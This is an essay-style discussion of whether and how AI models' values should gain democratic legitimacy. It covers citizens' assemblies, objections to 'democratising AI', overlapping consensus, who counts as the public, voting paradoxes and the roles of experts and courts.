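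Blind deference is therefore different from ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about encryption but votes for a party that shares her views on privacy isn't deferring blindly, whereas someone who picks a candidate by tossing a coin is.

Lafont objects to basing legitimacy on a random group's resemblance to the population, because such a group also reproduces the population's disagreements. If an assembly splits 26 to 14, an outsider has no more reason to think that the 26 share her values than that the 14 do.

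It seems too strong to call deference to a citizens' assembly blind. If 65 per cent of a representative group supports a rule after studying it, a person who knows nothing about her likely opinion has roughly a 65 per cent chance of being on the same side. Lafont accepts that people aren't deferring blindly to a majority if they do it because majority rule gives them the best chance of getting their way. But those odds are for an average citizen. A member of a small religious group who usually disagrees with most people has good reason to expect the assembly to decide against her.

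Lafont also denies that consent solves the problem. Citizens who let a dictator decide everything would not be living in a democracy, even if they could later take the power back. People also can't make a decision their own just by trusting that it is correct, because its implications for other questions depend on the reasons for it. A majority might allow gene editing of embryos because it thinks the technique is harmless, or because it thinks the benefits outweigh serious risks. Similarly, a rule that a chatbot should stay neutral on euthanasia would extend to many other subjects if the reason is that companies shouldn't influence moral opinion, but it might not if the reason is that the subject distresses people.

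Hélène Landemore, who has proposed a global assembly on the pace of AI, treats people chosen by lottery as representatives, just as elected politicians are, in *Open Democracy* (2020). Elections favour candidates who are ambitious, well connected and good at speaking, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance of holding power. She doesn't think a lottery is enough by itself. A majority should also have authorised the system, and citizens outside the assembly should be able to follow its work, contribute to it and call for a referendum.

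Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a blog post in defence of lotteries, suggests pairing a randomly selected chamber with an elected one. The public could then examine a bill before the elected chamber voted on it. Making the bill public would not by itself resolve Lafont's worry, which is about whether decisions match people's values. The elected chamber does more to address it, since voters can choose its members for their values.

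Lafont discusses a survey study by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien that complicates both positions. People who saw an assembly's members as like themselves were more willing to accept its decision, even after the researchers accounted for whether they liked the decision. But people also wanted the assembly to include members of the opposing camp. It seems that they didn't trust "ordinary people" in general, but that their trust wasn't limited to people who agreed with them either.

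In practice the two philosophers are closer than this suggests. Lafont supports assemblies that help the public decide, for example by testing a citizens' proposal before it goes to parliament or by explaining the arguments before a referendum. She would object if voters just copied the assembly. In her example, a proposal that 65 per cent of people support on reflection wins 80 per cent of the vote because people with no opinion follow the assembly's advice, which makes opponents look weaker than they are. Ireland's abortion assembly, which made a recommendation before voters decided, comes close to satisfying both philosophers. A global assembly on AI would be harder to defend on either view, because there is no world electorate to authorise it or vote on its proposals.

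### Does AI need democratic approval at all?

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI: AI does not need this kind of legitimation, existing institutions already do much of what participation is meant to do, participation uses up resources in ways that cause injustice, it creates moral blind spots of its own, and it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that worry its supporters. He still wants AI to be under democratic control, but would achieve this by making government agencies more democratic.

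In his argument about legitimation, Himmelreich says that participation takes time and money and may produce worse decisions. According to *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024), he thinks these drawbacks may be justified when something coerces people, affects their whole lives or draws them into a shared system of cooperation. He thinks AI adds none of these conditions. For example, a court that uses software to help decide who gets bail was already coercive before it bought the software.

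Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts depend on it. They also argue that nobody can separate a system's effects from those of the society around it, since whoever defines "fair" in the software affects what happens to particular groups. They want representative groups to have real power, including the power to refuse a system altogether, but don't want everyone to take part in everything.

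Under their broad definition of coercion, electricity is also coercive, but few people want a citizens' assembly to set the voltage. Governments do regulate electricity closely, however, and Himmelreich prefers roughly that kind of oversight for AI.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, offer a more useful test of when an AI's values need public approval. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat. If its user can easily switch to another assistant or walk to the butcher, the refusal is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket. But if nearly all shopping goes through that assistant, the people who wrote its rules are restricting what the user can do. On this view, the need for public approval grows as alternatives disappear, and a government could reduce it by ensuring that several differently trained models are available.

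However, competition protects only people who get to choose. A job applicant can't pick the model an employer uses to read applications. Users also gain little from a choice of five assistants if all five companies follow the same rule.

Himmelreich's point about existing institutions is stronger for laws than for a model's behaviour. Legislatures and regulators can already decide who pays when AI causes harm. No public body approves what a chatbot tells people about abortion, and many people would be alarmed if one did. A public process independent of both government and company might therefore be useful for questions about how a model should behave.

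People still disagree about whether AI should be democratised. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, while granting that democratising AI may have drawbacks. Some of the confusion arises because technology companies also use "democratising AI" to mean making AI easier to get. An essay from New Global Politics argues that access is at best a small part of democracy, which also requires a fair and equal way of making decisions.

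### Principles for people who disagree

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has made the best-known case for treating AI values as a political question. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he argues that developers should look for principles that people with different values can accept as fair, rather than look for the true moral theory and build it into machines. In his view, even someone who had found that theory could not persuade everyone else by evidence and argument alone, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree.

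One of several proposed ways to choose values legitimately is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights tend to improve people's lives. All of them could accept an AI model that respects human rights without agreeing on which reason is correct.

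AI ethics already shows some agreement of this kind, but it may be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI guidelines by Anna Jobin and colleagues. The guidelines converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these words meant. "Fairness" could require only that a system treat applicants without bias, or also that poor people share in the wealth it creates. Companies wrote more of the guidelines than any other kind of organisation, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were under-represented.

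A second way is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". People imagine choosing principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society, so they have no reason to favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would probably choose safety and perhaps opportunities for human control. They might also want AI to benefit the worst-off most, since any of them could be among the worst-off. A philosopher can do this exercise alone, so it produces reasons that others can weigh but not actual agreement.

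Voting and public discussion can supply that actual agreement. Gabriel thinks this matters most for systems that make decisions on a national or international scale. Similarly, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that when people use AI to exercise power over others, the AI's standards should be legitimate as well as fair.

In *A Matter of Principle*, a talk based on later work with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel (2025) criticised the common aim of making AI "helpful, honest and harmless". He argued that it gives too little guidance when people's interests conflict and doesn't justify a system's behaviour to the people affected. He proposed aligning AI with principles produced by fair processes.

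AI systems can't wait for a negotiation each time they act. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that they approximate what the parties would agree to, using fewer resources, and adds that different kinds of AI may need different principles. For example, a personal assistant could reasonably put its user first, but a system that allocates hospital beds could not.

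Steingrüber and Baum see two difficulties for any democratic version of this approach. People who disagree deeply may agree on so little that staff have to fill in the rest, which brings back the original problem. Someone also has to decide who votes and how before anyone can vote, and the vote itself can't justify that decision.

### Which public?

Deciding who votes is fairly easy for a city law. One common principle includes everyone a decision affects, and another includes only those it binds. For a New York law, both groups are mainly people who live or work in New York. For a chatbot used around the world, the two groups are very different. The chatbot may affect billions of people, including many who never use it, while arguably binding nobody who is free to stop using it.

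Most of the groups described so far came from a single city, region or country, and none represents everyone such a model affects. Huang and colleagues, whose participants were all American, argue that a team should state which public it consulted, so that nobody mistakes one group's preferences for everyone's. Doing so is more honest than speaking of "human values", but it gives a Kenyan user no reason to accept what Americans chose.

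Even with a worldwide sample, someone would have to decide how to divide the seats among countries. If 1,000 seats followed population, India would get about 180, China about 170, the United States about 40 and Switzerland one. Dividing them by number of users would favour countries where people can afford the product and the government allows it. Giving each country the same number would give each Swiss person about 160 times as much representation as each Indian. Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's people, were heavily over-represented in OpenAI's 2025 study.

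The organiser could instead let different places set different rules. Gabriel finds this appealing up to a point, since people would then live with principles their own society endorses. But he argues that it can't be the whole answer, because some societies support oppressive practices, decent societies still come into conflict over values, and a global technology is hard to divide into national versions.

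The best guide to whether a rule should be local or common is probably who bears the consequences. Steingrüber and Baum point out that AI has to follow legal and social norms as well as moral ones, and many of these are local. How formally a model should address a stranger can differ between Tokyo and Sydney without hurting anyone. Help with making a dangerous virus needs a common rule, because an outbreak can cross borders and one permissive version would defeat the restrictions on all the others.

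Many questions have some parts that can be settled locally and others that need a common answer. Suppose most people in a country want a model to condemn homosexuality. Local opinion could perhaps determine how the model describes religious teaching, but it should not determine whether the model may reveal a gay user's identity to the police, because the user would bear the consequences and the majority would not.

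Human rights are the obvious starting point for a common rule. Gabriel notes that rights against violence have wide support but leave many questions open. Rights to goods such as health care and education would give developers more guidance, but fewer people agree on them. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so someone would have to work out what they require of a chatbot.

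### When majorities contradict themselves

Even a perfectly chosen public can give a developer instructions that no model could follow. Suppose 90 people vote on three principles for answering adults' questions about drugs:

| Principle | Group A (30) | Group B (30) | Group C (30) | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer frankly about any risk that falls mainly on the person asking | Yes | Yes | No | 60 |
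| Treat drug use as a risk that falls mainly on the user | Yes | No | Yes | 60 |
| Decline to answer questions about drug use | No | Yes | Yes | 60 |

Each principle wins by two to one. The first two together require the model to answer frankly, and the third requires it to decline. Yet each person's votes are consistent. People in group B think drug use also harms families, so they see no reason for a frank answer. People in group C think it harms mainly the user, but don't believe a model should discuss every such risk.

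The organiser can now get either result by choosing what to ask. A vote on the first two principles leads to frank answers, while a vote on only the third leads to refusals. Each result would have the support of 60 of the 90 people, so a developer could truthfully claim a public mandate for whichever it preferred.

Requiring more than two-thirds support would prevent this contradiction. If all three principles passed, fewer than 30 of the 90 people would have rejected each one, making fewer than 90 rejections in all. At least one person would then have accepted all three, which nobody with consistent views can do. The threshold rises with the number of principles that clash only when taken together, to more than three quarters for four principles and more than four fifths for five.

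The high consensus score in Anthropic's experiment gave only partial protection of this kind, because each participant voted on a small share of the statements. In the example, a high threshold would also leave the model with no rule about drugs, because none of the three principles would pass.

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into a group decision, explains why no voting rule removes every such problem. Gabriel describes results, following from Kenneth Arrow's work, that any rule for turning people's rankings into a consistent group ranking breaks at least one seemingly mild condition. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a similar result for yes-or-no judgements like those in the table.

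These theorems rule out a perfect method, but some methods are better than others. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what form the answers should take and how to combine them. Developers who train models on many people's judgements already combine them somehow, so their choice is whether to examine the method they use.

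Social choice theory lets developers compare voting methods by their properties. For instance, a developer may want a method whose outcome does not change when someone adds near-copies of an option. Otherwise a campaign could help or harm an idea just by submitting it in ten versions. For the 90 voters, a developer could give priority to either general principles or specific cases, and announce which before the vote.

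Conitzer and colleagues also consider having several AI systems instead of forcing everyone to share one. Groups A and C could then use models with different rules about drugs. That works for choices that mainly affect the user, but group B's objection is that drug use significantly affects other people too. Social choice theory can't resolve that dispute or, as Gabriel points out, settle whose views should count.

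### Should experts or basic rights limit the choice?

One argument for relying on experts is that majorities make mistakes. Gabriel notes that people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal, and that we may be doing the same. In many places, a model that followed majority opinion in 1800 would have defended slavery. Moral philosophers might notice an error that most people miss.

But experts are also shaped by their time, and philosophers disagree with each other about most of the hard cases. People who disagree with a philosopher about euthanasia have less reason to defer than they would to an engineer about whether a bridge will stand, because there is no accepted way to check the philosopher's view. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts may have biases that disadvantage particular groups, although supporters of public participation would still have to show that the public does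 better.

One argument that values chosen this way are legitimate comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each has a 40 per cent chance, it is right only about 2 per cent of the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the theorem could also be used to justify a panel of experts, and that it assumes there is a correct answer. Assembly members who have all listened to the same speakers are also not very independent of one another.

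Experts could also take moral uncertainty into account, using a rule that William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend. It scores each option under several moral views and weights the scores by how likely each view is to be true. With invented numbers, the drug question might look like this:

| | Respecting choice matters most (60% likely) | Preventing harm matters most (40% likely) | Weighted score |
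|---|---|---|---|
| Answer frankly | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Decline | −5 | 10 | 1 |

The model should decline, even though the view that favours answering is more likely to be true, because a frank answer would be very bad if the other view were true. Gabriel objects that this kind of calculation doesn't remove the need to persuade other people. Someone who reasonably thinks the view that favours answering is 80 per cent likely would conclude that the model should answer, and has no reason to accept the experts' numbers.

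Lafont argues that majority support alone does not make a decision about fundamental rights legitimate. Citizens should be able to challenge the decision in court, where judges have to address their arguments. If they lose, they still have written reasons that they can criticise and use to reopen the public debate. This right to challenge would matter to a small religious group if a large majority wanted a model to mock its beliefs.

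The argument against giving courts this power is that people disagree about rights too. German law bans some hateful speech that American law protects, though both countries claim to respect free expression. If judges settle the question, a few people's interpretation replaces everyone else's. A majority vote at least treats each person's interpretation equally.

Another problem is that users usually have no court where they can challenge a model's rules. A company could set up a review board, but the company would be choosing its own judges. An independent body would need the power to overturn a rule and a duty to publish its reasons.

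Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts or the public alone may not be enough, and suggest dividing the work. For the drug question, pharmacologists could explain doses and dangers, and an assembly could decide how much weight to give freedom and safety. Experts could then point out considerations the members had missed and send the assembly's rule back to them. Giving the experts a veto would be riskier, because they could easily end up using a veto over "unsafe" rules to block rules they dislike.
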